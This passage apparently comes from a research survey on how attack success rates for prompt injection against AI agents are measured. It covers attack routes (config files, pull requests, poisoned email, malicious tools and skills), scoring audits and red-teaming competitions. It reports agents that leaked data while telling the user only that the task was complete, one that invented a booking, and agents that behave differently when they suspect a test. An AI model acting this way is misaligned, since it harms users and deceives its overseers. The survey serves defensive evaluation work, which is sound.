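If an attack succeeds in 0 of 5 attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 43.4% by the 95% Wilson interval, or 52% by the more cautious Clopper-Pearson interval. If it succeeds in all 5, the true rate could be as low as 56.6% by the Wilson interval.

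Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time and attempts are independent. Five test runs would all fail 59% of the time, but an outsider who submitted ten pull requests would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester would need 73 runs with no success to bring the Wilson upper limit on the success rate below 5%.

The researchers also checked whether their results depended on the exact wording. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote ten paraphrases of each payload for each route, and the researchers ran each paraphrase once on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 configuration-file versions succeeded and all 20 pull-request versions failed. The difference between the routes is therefore not due to wording, at least for this model and these two goals.

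### The same attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face

Isbarov and colleagues adapted the two Claude attacks to GitLab, another code-hosting service, and to a pull-request agent on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The configuration-file attacks succeeded in all five runs on both platforms, as they had on GitHub.

The pull-request attacks failed every time on GitHub and GitLab. On Hugging Face, the credential theft succeeded in all five runs, and the attack to get flawed code approved succeeded in one of five. The researchers suggest that the Hugging Face agent may give pull-request text the same authority as a configuration file, but they didn't inspect the agent to confirm this. A result from one live system can therefore fail to carry over to another, even when the attacker's goal and the scoring method stay the same.

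### Controlled copies and real tools

Some studies combine working software with substitutes for outside services. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs each agent in an isolated Linux container with a working shell, file system and local web and mail services. It replaces external services, such as banking and social media, with controlled counterparts that follow the real ones' interfaces and data formats. Before each task, a program fills these services with the necessary messages, accounts and files so that the attacker's goal is achievable. The framework has 496 tasks and works with the OpenClaw, Hermes and NanoClaw harnesses. Running the same tasks with the same model on each harness would measure the harness's effect directly, but the main results, for 12 models, use only OpenClaw.

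LivePI also tested three of those models, again on OpenClaw, so results from live accounts can be roughly compared with those from controlled counterparts. The AgentCanary figures are unsafe outcome rates. An outcome counts as unsafe if a language-model judge scored its safety at 0.5 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The rates cover 181 tasks in which the attacker's text is mixed in with ordinary content, and the range is across three standard ways of wording the injection.

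| Model | LivePI, email | LivePI, to-do file | AgentCanary, indirect injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% | 0% | 0–0.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6% | 12% | 3.3–13.8% |
| GLM-5 | 6% | 50% | 1.1–9.4% |

The email rates are close to the AgentCanary ranges, but GLM-5's rate for the to-do file is far above its AgentCanary range. The attacks, tasks and judges all differ, so the similarity for email is weak evidence that the counterparts behave like real accounts. GLM-5's result for the file shows that switching to another surface on the same live machine can change the rate more than moving from a live mailbox to a controlled environment.

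The wording of an injection can have an equally large effect. For the same tasks and tools, MiniMax-M2.5's unsafe outcome rate is 1.1% with one standard injection and 26% with another.

AgentCanary's averages also vary with how the attack begins. Across the 12 models, the unsafe outcome rate is 9% for indirect injection, 42% when the agent's stored memory already contains malicious rules, and 62% when the agent has a malicious add-on, called a skill. The last two rates apply only after an attacker has corrupted the memory or persuaded someone to install the skill. An operator estimating how often a deployed system would suffer such an attack would also need to know how often that first step succeeds. AgentCanary's overall rates, from 12.9% to 61.7% depending on the model, also include cases with no attacker, in which the agent mishandles an ambiguous request, so they aren't attack success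 rates in the sense used for LivePI.

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs actual tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. The researchers started with popular tools from a public registry and excluded any that required payment, needed extra configuration or had unstable connections. The remaining 304 tools reliably worked as described. This selection makes tests repeatable, but it removes some of the failures and account restrictions that agents encounter in deployment. The attacker controls a tool server that the agent already uses. The researchers made 405 malicious tools by altering the names, descriptions, inputs or responses of ordinary ones.

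Across 2,000 attack cases, ten models had an average ASR of 40.35%, ranging from 19.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 60.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The most successful of the 12 kinds of attack, at 76.5%, adds an unnecessary input to a tool and asks the agent to fill in the name of its language model. It counts as a success if the agent does so. Other attacks have more serious goals, such as altering a phone number in a personal file or ending a running program, and the test checks whether the file was altered or the program ended.

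Real tools can confirm that an action happened, but someone still has to judge how much it matters. For example, three of the 12 kinds of attack only try to get the model's name. Without them, the average attack success rate (ASR) across all models falls from 40% to 35%, and GPT-5's falls from 37% to 21%.

MSB also tested a malicious tool that returned a false error message with instructions for fixing it. The attack succeeded 39% of the time when the agent had no genuine version of the tool, and 15% when the genuine tool was also available and the malicious one had a similar name. Part of the drop presumably comes from agents that chose the genuine tool and never received the false error. A test that forces the agent to use the attacker's tool can't measure how often agents would avoid the attack this way.

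### Tests on commercial products

Researchers can also attack a finished product with its vendor's own harness and settings. Isbarov and colleagues describe AIShellJack, a 2025 framework that tests two coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. It places 314 payloads in rule files, which the assistants read as project instructions, and draws on a public collection of such files. The attacks got the assistants to run malicious commands with success rates of up to 84%.

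Like the configuration-file attacks on GitHub, this attack exploits the trust that a harness gives to instruction files. But in AIShellJack, the developer has already adopted the rule file and is present while the assistant works, whereas in GitInject, the file arrives with an outsider's proposal and the agent runs unattended. The 84% therefore can't serve as an estimate for automated code review.

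*Imprompter* (2024) tested, on an earlier generation of agents, whether an attack can be prepared without access to the product's model. The researchers used an open-weight model to compute obscure-looking text that makes an agent collect personal details from a conversation and send them to an attacker. The attack succeeded in nearly 80% of end-to-end tests on Le Chat, Mistral's commercial assistant. An attack developed on a local substitute can therefore work on a real product. But Mistral also publishes open models, and an attack may carry over less well to a product whose model has no close open relative.

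### Defences on live agents

Zhao and colleagues also tested a defence on the live OpenClaw agent. It scans incoming text for typical injection phrases, then checks every tool call against a set of rules before the call runs. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the model, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to 0%. In a separate set of ordinary tasks with 899 tool calls, the defence held eight calls for human approval and blocked one.

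The zero assumes the human refuses every malicious call the defence holds for approval. The researchers also wrote seven of the rules for the resources in their test, such as the wallet, and they don't claim general protection. An attacker who knew the rules might find an action they don't cover.

The defences for code review interfere more clearly with the agent's ordinary work. Isbarov and colleagues combined three measures: keeping the access token off the disk, restricting the agent's tools, and deleting text files of the type used for agent instructions from the proposed change. These reduced successful attacks from nine to two, while the agent still completed four of five ordinary reviews. Refusing to review changes from people outside a trusted list stopped the last two attacks, but the agent then completed only three of the five reviews. This filter would stop any attack from an unlisted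 outsider because the agent never runs, so stopping every attack is no evidence that the agent has become harder to manipulate.

### What live tests leave out

The results of a live test depend on the settings the testers chose. LivePI kept OpenClaw's default policy, which lets any member of a group address the agent, so an operator with a stricter policy would face fewer group-chat attacks. For the Gemini tests on GitHub, Isbarov and colleagues changed the workflow's trigger so that it could use the repository's secrets when reviewing outsiders' changes. They argue that this is a natural choice for projects that want fully automatic reviews, but with the standard trigger there would have been no key to steal. All of their workflows also run without a maintainer's approval. In September 2026, a search of GitHub found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Claude's review tool, but that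 count doesn't measure how many projects use the vulnerable settings.

Test accounts also lack the history that builds up over months of use. A working mailbox has old conversations, known contacts and forgotten passwords, any of which could help or hinder an attack. AgentCanary partly addresses this with 77 attacks that span several sessions, where early requests plant something harmful and a later, innocent-looking request activates it. Their average unsafe outcome rate is 51%. But these sequences are written for the test, and AgentCanary resets the environment between tasks.

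A live test also cannot measure how often real attacks succeed. LivePI gives each combination of presentation and goal equal weight, whereas real attackers may send thousands of copies of one email and never join a group chat. Owners may also notice an attack and intervene, and vendors may change a product after the test. Isbarov and colleagues reported their findings to the affected companies and warn that any of their results may have changed since.

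Testing on more realistic systems also increases the danger to outsiders. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

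## Audits of how attack success is scored

Testers who run the same attack on the same agent can report different attack success rates (ASRs) if they count different events as success. The choice of definition alone can change the ASR by a factor of ten or more.

### One attack under five definitions

The poisoned email tells an agent that is answering a user's mail to send an inbox summary to an outside address. In the first of three invented runs, the agent writes the summary and tries to send it, but the company's mail server rejects the message. The agent keeps trying until it reaches its step limit and leaves the user's emails unanswered. In the second, it ignores the instruction and answers the emails. In the third, it answers the emails and also puts the summary in a calendar invitation, which reaches the attacker.

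| What counts as success | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent starts on the attacker's task | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| The agent calls the mail-sending tool | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| It calls that tool with the attacker's address and the summary | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| The attacker receives the summary | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| The user's task fails | Yes | No | No | 33% |

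Checking only the tool's name gives an attack success rate of 100%, because the user's request already requires the agent to send mail. Checking the tool's arguments and checking what the attacker received both give 33%, but they count different runs as successes.

The right definition of attack success depends on the purpose of the test. An operator worried about stolen data needs to know what the attacker received. A developer training a model to resist injections may care more about whether the model started on the attacker's task, since a mail server's rule can block an attack without making the model more resistant. The malfunction attacks in *Breaking Agents* aim to make the user's task fail, and the agent itself judged whether the task had failed.

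Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, reviewed 274 papers and found that attack benchmarks are fragmented and lack universally comparable metrics other than attack success rate. They also found many benchmarks for attacks through user requests and tool responses, but few for attacks through messages between agents.

### Diverted agents and completed attacks

WASP, a benchmark that tests web agents on sandboxed websites, measures how often an injection diverts the agent and how often the agent completes the attacker's goal. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) reports that the injections diverted agents in 17% to 86% of cases, but the agents completed the attacker's full goal in at most 16%.

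*When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites WASP for "attack success rates between 16% and 86%", which is almost exactly WASP's diversion range. A reader who took the 86% as the share of attacks that achieved their goal would overestimate that share at least fivefold.

An agent diverted by an injection may still fail to complete the attack, either because it returns to the user's task or because it lacks the skill to do what the attacker wants. If it lacks the skill, a more capable model could complete more attacks even if injections diverted it no more often, so an older agent's low completion rate would be a poor estimate of its successor's. Testers can check whether an agent has the skill by giving it the attacker's goal as an ordinary task, as AgentDojo does.

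The attacker's goal also affects the success rate. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tests web agents on 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 attack attempts per task. Some attacks only have to change the agent's answer, while others have to change something in the application. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for 41% of the answer-only attacks and 8% of those that required a change to the application, and GPT-5.5 for 81% and 29%. The models' overall rates, 31% and 65%, imply that about 70% of the tasks had answer-only goals. These overall rates far overstate the risk for an operator mainly concerned about unauthorised changes.

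### Defects in a test harness

Scoring can also go wrong by accident. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a prompt injection benchmark and the harness that ran it, and found four defects that produced believable but incorrect results.

The harness inserted the attacker's text only if a description field matched one of four fixed phrases, so 39 of the 43 payloads never reached the agent's environment. The harness still counted all 43 scenarios as attacks. In those 39 scenarios, the agents encountered whatever the default environment contained, so the results mostly reflect one crude payload repeated dozens of times. The effect on the attack success rate depends on how the model responds to that payload, and Shaw gives no single correction.

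The harness also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, regardless of the arguments. Shaw scored 258 stored runs by this rule and then by a stricter rule that checks the arguments. The ASR fell from 21.7% (56 runs) to 1.2% (3 runs), so 53 of the recorded successes were false. Because both scores come from the same runs, the scoring rule alone explains the difference.

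Another defect made defences look more disruptive than they were. Many ordinary tasks needed files or emails that the shared environment didn't contain. When a tool couldn't find them, the harness counted this as the defence blocking a legitimate request. It did this even when no defence was running. Correcting this lowered the false rejection rate from 10.3% to 6.7% over 282 runs without an attack. The harness also saved only overall percentages, so nobody could have discovered the other defects from its results.

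The largest correction was for Llama 3.1 8B, which had an ASR of 62.8% in the old harness but followed none of 43 injections in Shaw's replacement, although it opened the poisoned content in 41 cases. This comparison isolates the effect of scoring less well than the rescoring does, because the new harness also changed which payloads reached the model and what each environment contained. Zero successes in 43 cases is also compatible with a true rate of up to 8%. Shaw warns that the model might still follow cruder injections or ones tuned to it.

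The replacement harness refuses to start a test if any of these problems is present:

- The place specified for the attacker's text doesn't exist.
- The user's task would never lead the agent to read that place.
- The success condition refers to a tool or database column that doesn't exist.
- The environment lacks something the user's task needs.

It also stores every tool call with its arguments and result, so others can rescore the runs. A separate set of ten trivial tasks checks whether a model can call tools at all. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B failed all ten, and Shaw treats its attack success rate as unmeasurable because an agent that can't call tools would appear perfectly secure.

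These checks don't guarantee a complete definition of success, since a condition that names only the mail tool would still miss the calendar invitation in the third invented run. Shaw's audit covers only one benchmark, so it doesn't show how common these defects are.

### Grading the severity of an attack

A deleted draft and a leaked customer list count the same under a yes-or-no score. Owiredu-Ashley proposes grading each run by the worst thing the attack made the agent do.

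| Level | Worst outcome in the run |
|---|---|
| 0 | No harmful effect |
| 1 | The agent attempts a harmful action, but a control blocks it |
| 2 | A reversible action that affects only the user |
| 3 | An irreversible action that affects only the user |
| 4 | An effect on another person, an outside address or shared data |
| 5 | Someone gains access or other privileges |
| 6 | Two or more completed harmful actions of increasing severity |

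A program assigns the level by comparing the arguments of the agent's tool calls with the attacker's goal. For example, it checks whether an email went to the attacker's address. It does not use AgentDojo's result. The method works only when the goal has an identifiable target, so Owiredu-Ashley excluded an injection whose recipients varied.

In 50 runs without a defence, GPT-4o mini had an ASR of 48% by AgentDojo's count, but 35 of the runs (70%) reached level 3 or higher. Some of the difference is probably because two of the five attacker goals required the agent to send data out and then delete something. An agent that did only the first part would have leaked data without completing the goal. Counting only completed goals can therefore understate harm, whereas counting tool names overstated it in Shaw's audit.

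The scale also changes how well spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text with special delimiters, appears to work. With spotlighting, the ASR fell from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs at level 5 or 6 rose from one to three. Owiredu-Ashley concludes that the remaining attacks became more dangerous, but one and three runs out of 50 are too few to rule out chance.

### Who decides whether an attack worked

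Testers can score an attack by asking the agent what happened, having a language model grade a record of the run, or inspecting the resulting files, messages and accounts. Each method can count failed attacks as successes and miss attacks that succeeded.

| Judge | Wrongly counts a success when | Misses a success when |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | The agent claims an action it never completed | The agent doesn't mention what it did for the attacker |
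| A language-model grader | Legitimate content looks suspicious | Harm depends on several steps together |
| Inspection of the resulting state | The user's own task caused the change | The harm appears somewhere the check doesn't cover |

An agent's report is especially unreliable after a successful attack. In Shaw's test of GPT-5.6 Terra without a defence, one of 43 attacks succeeded. The agent sent the data to the attacker but told the user only that the ordinary task was complete, so a tester who relied on its report would have recorded an attack success rate of zero.

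The final message can also change the score when the agent's actions don't. Hashmi and colleagues compared 9,449 pairs of simulated web runs with and without an attack. In 29.1% of pairs, the agent succeeded at the user's task without the attack and failed with it. In 13.4% of those cases, it took exactly the same actions in both runs and only its final message differed. For example, the simulator responded to a click on the submit button with a notice that it had blocked the submission, and the agent told the user. In another 5.5% of pairs, the agent failed without the attack and succeeded with it, so chance probably explains some of the 29.1% too.

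Language-model graders can examine an agent's actions as well as its claims, but suspicious wording may mislead them. Pinjari and Saint-Germain used Llama 3.3 70B to generate and then review a collection of agent runs. The collection included 1,500 harmless runs designed to resemble attacks, such as one in which an agent forwards a document to the company's own audit address. The reviewer rejected 1,494 of them, often because it misclassified legitimate content as malicious. The researchers also checked 1,200 runs from the whole collection by hand and confirmed that these objections were mistaken. The reviewer was checking the quality of a dataset, not counting successful attacks, so its error rate doesn't apply directly to measurements of attack success rate.

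Owiredu-Ashley got much better results from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received a list of the agent's tool calls, with a summary of the arguments and whether each call succeeded, and was told to judge only what the agent did. Across 188 runs, they assigned the same severity level as the program 86% to 97% of the time. When they were wrong, they usually rated the harm too high. But all three gave level 4 to every level 6 run, apparently because they considered only the single worst action. The sample had only three such runs, so it is weak evidence of how often graders make this mistake.

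Checking the resulting state avoids misleading claims and wording, but the tester has to know where to look and be able to tell the attacker's effects from the user's. An email to an outside address, for example, may be what the user requested.

### The Singapore and Korea joint test

Two government institutes, the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes, ran the same scenarios through separate test systems, which shows how much results can vary even when testers share tasks and scoring criteria. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise, which tested whether agents would leak sensitive information during routine work with no attacker involved. One such task was writing welcome emails from files that also contained passwords.

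The institutes designed 12 scenarios and ran each ten times on three models in both systems, for 720 runs. Singapore used mock or locally installed tools, while Korea used live or locally installed ones, including a real Slack workspace. Another language model played the user and, with separate instructions, graded the runs. It answered 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions about each task, such as whether any email contained an API key.

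On the six scenarios that Singapore designed, the same model completed 58% of its runs correctly and safely in Singapore's system but only 35% in Korea's. Each figure comes from 60 runs, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The two systems differed in both their tools and how the agent communicated with the user, so the test can't separate the effects of these differences.

The simulated users also caused problems. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the user model began acting as an assistant. In one case, the agent reported that it had scheduled a meeting, and the "user" offered to look for the meeting notes and schedule it. These runs usually recovered without an apparent effect on the scores. More seriously, in Korea's flight-booking scenario, a simulated user invented a reservation number and flight details when the agent couldn't find the booking, and the agent continued with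 this false information. Another user offered to make the booking itself. Giving the user model more detailed background information reduced these errors.

In an attack test, a simulated user that improvises could raise the attack success rate by approving a payment that a real user would refuse, or lower it by taking over the task before the agent reaches the attacker's text.

People reviewed about a tenth of the runs to check the grader. They agreed with it on 405 of 408 questions in Singapore's sample and 390 of 408 in Korea's. A disagreement on one question can change the verdict on a whole run, and agreement on the verdicts for Singapore's runs was lower, at 91.7%.

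Most disagreements were about how to interpret a question. In one run, the agent had to summarise a list of software issues without revealing sensitive data, but it read only their titles. The grader marked the data as safely handled, while the human reviewer considered the question inapplicable because the agent had never opened the sensitive text.

Baek and colleagues exclude inapplicable safety questions from the safety score and report how common they are. On Korea's scenarios, 2.5% of one model's safety questions were inapplicable in Singapore's system and 19.1% in Korea's. An attack success rate (ASR) can likewise include or exclude attacks the agent never read. If an agent opens 20 of 50 poisoned emails and obeys five, the ASR is 10% across all 50 emails but 25% across the 20 it opened.

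### Agents that suspect a test

If an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, its measured attack success rate may not apply to deployment, even if the scoring is perfect. Baek and colleagues found explicit signs of suspicion only in the flight-booking scenario. After an error with a payment card, one agent concluded that the website was a demonstration and looked for a test payment button. Another couldn't open the booking site, so it made up a reservation and added the flights to the calendar.

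An agent that assumes the money isn't real might obey an attacker more readily, which would raise the attack success rate (ASR). It might also falsely claim to have carried out the attacker's instruction. A grader that relied on that claim would count a success, while one that checked the account would not.

Other evidence suggests that agents are more cautious when they suspect they are being tested. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tests whether agents pursue instrumental behaviours, meaning actions useful as a means to some other goal. It searched 1,680 runs for signs that agents thought they were in a test. Most of the matches were irrelevant, such as references to an evaluator in the task itself. The clear cases came mostly from Gemini Pro and usually accompanied a refusal or a safe solution, although in one case the agent went ahead with the behaviour under test. If agents respond to injections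 in the same way, tests will underestimate the ASR in deployment. But the search can't show that suspicion caused the caution, and it misses any suspicion that agents don't express.

A controlled comparison would present the same task in two ways. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) does this with the open model GPT-OSS-20B, comparing exam-style prompts with prompts phrased like ordinary requests. It measures accuracy, caution and formatting, but not responses to attacks. The same method could test injections by running each attack in both an obviously artificial mailbox and a realistic one.

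The possible size of the effect depends on how often agents become suspicious. Let q be the share of test runs in which the agent suspects a test, p the ASR in the other runs, and s the ASR in the suspicious ones. The measured rate is then

p + q(s − p).

Suppose attacks succeed in 20% of the runs where the agent isn't suspicious, and the agent is suspicious in 10% of all runs. The measured success rate is 18% if the agent resists every attack in the suspicious runs and 28% if it obeys every one. Rare suspicion therefore can't explain a large gap between a test and a deployed system, but if agents often hide their suspicion, it could be much more common than it appears in the transcripts.

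### Defences that look good on simple tasks

A low ASR can also come from tasks that are too easy to defend. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that most existing benchmarks let an agent plan all its actions before it reads anything an attacker could control. By its count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. A defence can then block attacks by holding the agent to its original plan, which rarely stops the agent from completing the user's task.

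Existing benchmarks also contain few helpful outside instructions, such as a checkout page that tells the agent to log in first. A defence that ignores every outside instruction therefore looks better on these benchmarks than it would in ordinary use.

AgentDyn's 60 tasks all require replanning and include at least one helpful instruction. They take 7.1 steps on average, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo, and the agent chooses from 33 tools instead of 20. Combining the tasks with attacker goals gives 560 cases. These are the results for GPT-4o.

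| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool call | 63% | 56% | 31% |
| PromptGuard2 | Discards tool outputs that appear to contain an injection | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| Tool filter | Selects the permitted tools at the start | 8% | 5% | 4% |
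| DRIFT | Makes a plan and checks later changes to it | 30% | 27% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Turns the user's request into a fixed program | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL has a near-zero ASR and high task completion on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn it completes no tasks. Its ASR of zero there is therefore no evidence that it could protect a working agent on such tasks. The tool filter has a similar problem, because it removes tools that seem unnecessary at the start but turn out to be essential.

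Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections, remains much more useful. It completes 53% of tasks under attack, but its ASR is 9.0% on AgentDyn, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo. The benchmarks also differ in their attacks and tools, so the harder tasks may not be the only reason for the increase. The original Llama model has an ASR of 12% on AgentDyn but completes only about a tenth of the tasks even without an attack, so comparing only the ASRs would hide most of SecAlign's advantage.

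AgentDyn's tools are simulated too, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that its attacks are relatively weak against the latest models. Agents often lowered their completion rates by stopping to ask for confirmation, so the researchers told them to finish every task without asking. In a deployed system, a request for confirmation might be the user's only chance to stop an attack.

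## Public attack competitions and reports from products in use

Most of the attacks described so far came from small research teams, who wrote them once and then ran them in batches. A real attacker can watch an attack fail, rewrite it and try again. Public competitions come closer to this by offering prizes to anyone who can break a set of agents, but those agents use simulated tools. Security researchers also publish attacks on real products, but their reports usually cover only the attacks that worked.

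### The 2025 agent red-teaming competition

Gray Swan, a company that hosts attack competitions and sells security testing, ran a month-long competition in March and April 2025, with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents running on 22 language models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

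The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools and rules the agent must not break. In one, a medical assistant must not show a user another patient's records. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. They could talk to the agent directly or plant instructions in data it would read, such as a log entry. Automated judges scored the submissions, and experts from the British and American safety institutes could review appeals.

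More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke its rules for every target behaviour. The table gives the average ASRs.

| Type of violation | Direct attack | Indirect injection | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential data | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Adopting a conflicting objective | 7.0% | None listed | 7.0% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
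| All | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Indirect injections succeeded almost five times as often as direct attacks. Participants chose their own routes and wrote different attacks for each, so this doesn't prove that the same text becomes five times as effective when planted in a document.

Zou and colleagues define the ASR, here 12.7%, as successes divided by user sessions. The share of attempts that succeeded is lower, at about 3.4% (62,000 out of 1.8 million). If a session can contain several attempts, that would explain at least part of the difference.

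Attacks succeeded least often against Claude models. OpenAI's o3 was added late, which the researchers think may have inflated its attack success rate, perhaps because participants already had working attacks to reuse. More capable models weren't consistently harder to attack. For example, GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but was not proportionally more robust.

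### The 2026 indirect injection competition

A later Gray Swan competition tested only indirect injection and required the attack to stay hidden from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with ordinary tools, 15 coding agents, and 8 agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

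Each scenario starts partway through a conversation, and the participant inserts the attacker's text into something the agent has just received. The participant can read the conversation so far and knows exactly which action the attack must make the agent take. In one scenario, the user asks about urgent emails, and the attacker's email must make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

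A program checks whether the agent took the target action. A language model then rates the agent's final message from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, which always include whether the message hides the attack. The message must pass a threshold of 7 on each criterion. Nine of the 41 scenarios use only one of these two checks. Participants could try an attack and read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for scoring.

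Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model, with an ASR of 8.5%. Kimi K2 had an ASR of 4.8%, and the three Claude models had ASRs of 1.3% (Haiku 4.5), 1.0% (Sonnet 4.5) and 0.5% (Opus 4.5). Capability doesn't explain the difference between Gemini and Kimi, because both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge. Across the 13 models, the correlation between GPQA Diamond scores and ASR was weak and could easily be due to chance.

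### What the competition rates count

The ASR of 3.2% in the 2026 competition is the number of successful attacks divided by all attempts, including those that participants never submitted for scoring. Dividing the same 8,648 successes by the 67,634 submissions would give 12.8%. But participants had read the agent's response before submitting, so the higher figure partly measures how well they recognised a success.

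The concealment rule lowers the rates more for some models than for others. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those attempts passed the check on the final message. For Claude Opus 4.5, 23.7% of such attempts passed that check, so its ASR of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini's rate is 17 times that of Opus if the attack has to stay hidden, but about eight times if any harmful action counts. An operator whose agent runs unattended may care more about the second comparison, since nobody may read the final message in time to stop the damage.

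Attackers can also eventually break many scenarios even when few of their attempts succeed. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly 320 for each of the 37 scenarios in the final results. They succeeded at least once in 13 of these scenarios (35%), compared with all 37 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks, because real attackers would rarely know as much about the conversation as the participants did. But the rates are averages over all participants, including beginners and people whose ideas failed. An attacker who starts with proven attacks can do much better. When the organisers reran 2,679 winning attacks on all the models, the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro was 45%, more than five times its rate in the competition.

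The number of attempts also makes the rates look more precise than they are. The 95% interval for agents with ordinary tools is only 4.68% to 4.96%, but about 50 people accounted for 88% of the activity. Another competition with different leading participants could produce a rate well outside that interval.

### How attacks carry over between models

The organisers of the 2026 competition took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario and ran them on every model. The table shows how often these attacks succeeded, grouped by the model they had originally broken.

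| Model the attacks first broke | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that broke a robust model usually worked on weaker ones too, but attacks rarely carried over from weak models to robust ones. Zou and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025, and found that models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that to overcome strong safety training, an attack has to exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions.

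Participants' methods may explain part of the pattern. Someone could develop an attack on a weak model and then adapt it for a stronger one, so an attack that broke Opus might already work on several other models. The 44 attacks on Opus are also a small sample, and a fairly narrow one because they come from at most 13 scenarios.

Many winning attacks also failed when the organisers reran them on the model they had broken. On the Claude and GPT models, they worked again at least half the time. If an attack works only half the time on its original model, a 50% success rate on a second model is not a drop. Testers should therefore compare each transfer rate with the rerun rate on the original model.

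A model's overall transfer rate depends on which attacks are in the collection. Opus had the lowest rate, 2.5%, and Qwen3 VL had the highest, 53%. But 344 of the attacks came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from Opus, so the collection consists mainly of attacks that broke weaker models. Each model's rate also counts the attacks that originally broke that model. These account for at least 22 of the roughly 67 successes on Opus, so attacks that originally broke other models succeeded on Opus at most about 1.7% of the time.

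Some attacks needed hardly any changes to work in new scenarios. One template presents the whole conversation as a simulation and gives the attacker's instructions as settings on the simulation's control panel. One participant used 63 nearly identical versions of it to succeed in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

All these reruns changed the model but kept the scenario and tools fixed in the competition's own test environment, so they measure transfer between models. Measuring transfer between environments requires a paired test, like the one Isbarov and colleagues ran on GitHub. An attack could work on every model in the competition and still fail in a product that blocks the resulting tool call.

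### The claim that the attacks work on production systems

In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the 2025 competition, Zou (2025) said that the attacks "actually transfer to production systems, which is surprising", but he named no product and gave no number of attacks tried or success rate. The transfer rate he did give, 15% to 50%, is between models. Zou infers from it that an injection circulating in the wild would probably also affect a listener's own agent. That is a reasonable warning about the model inside the agent, but it assumes that the rest of the deployed system wouldn't stop the attack.

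Dziemian (2026) argues in a Gray Swan post about the 2026 competition, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, that even a 0.5% success rate matters because deployed agents may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But the 0.5% is a share of deliberate attacks, and most outside inputs are presumably harmless. The research paper on the competition warns against reading the rates as measures of security in real deployments. Gray Swan sells tools for testing and monitoring agents, which gives it a commercial interest in the post's stronger claim.

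Rates in deployment would probably differ for several reasons. The organisers asked vendors to switch off the filters that some run by default, and most models ran with step-by-step reasoning disabled. In the scenarios with ordinary tools, the tool outputs were either prepared responses or text generated by a language model.

In the competition, attacks on coding agents succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 4.8% for agents with ordinary tools. The coding scenarios used conversations from real coding tools, and Dziemian and colleagues think this may explain the lower rate, perhaps because the models had seen similar material in safety training. If so, artificial test scenarios make agents look more vulnerable than they are. But the coding scenarios also had different target actions and attacks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of realism.

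The organisers could support the claim about production systems by running a random sample of the winning attacks on finished products, with the vendors' own harnesses and filters, and publishing every result. The *Imprompter* tests on Mistral's Le Chat show that researchers can measure success rates on a finished product.

### Fixed attack sets and persistent attackers

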